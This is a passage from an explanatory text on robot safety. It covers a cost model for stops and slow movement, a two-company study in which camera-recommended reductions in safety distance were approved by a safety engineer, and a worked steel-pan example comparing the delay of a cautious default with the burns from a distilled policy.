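where $\hat\lambda$ is the rate of stops, $v$ the permitted speed, $v_{\text{nom}}$ the normal speed, and $c_s$ and $c_p$ the time lost to stops and to slow movement.

In one cell this reduced the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres while still meeting the separation requirement. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells. The camera only recommended the change, and a safety engineer had to approve it, so a camera error could not make the cell less safe. Bajrami and colleagues still could not find a third company to take part, and the two participating companies were reluctant to alter a safety system that had already passed inspection.

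For the steel pan, the corresponding default is to fetch the mitt unless a thermometer or a reliable history shows that the pan is cold. If 5% of 10,000 pans are hot and the robot has no such evidence for any of them, it makes 9,500 unnecessary trips. At 20 seconds each, these trips add about 53 hours of delay, whereas the distilled student's policy results in 475 burns.
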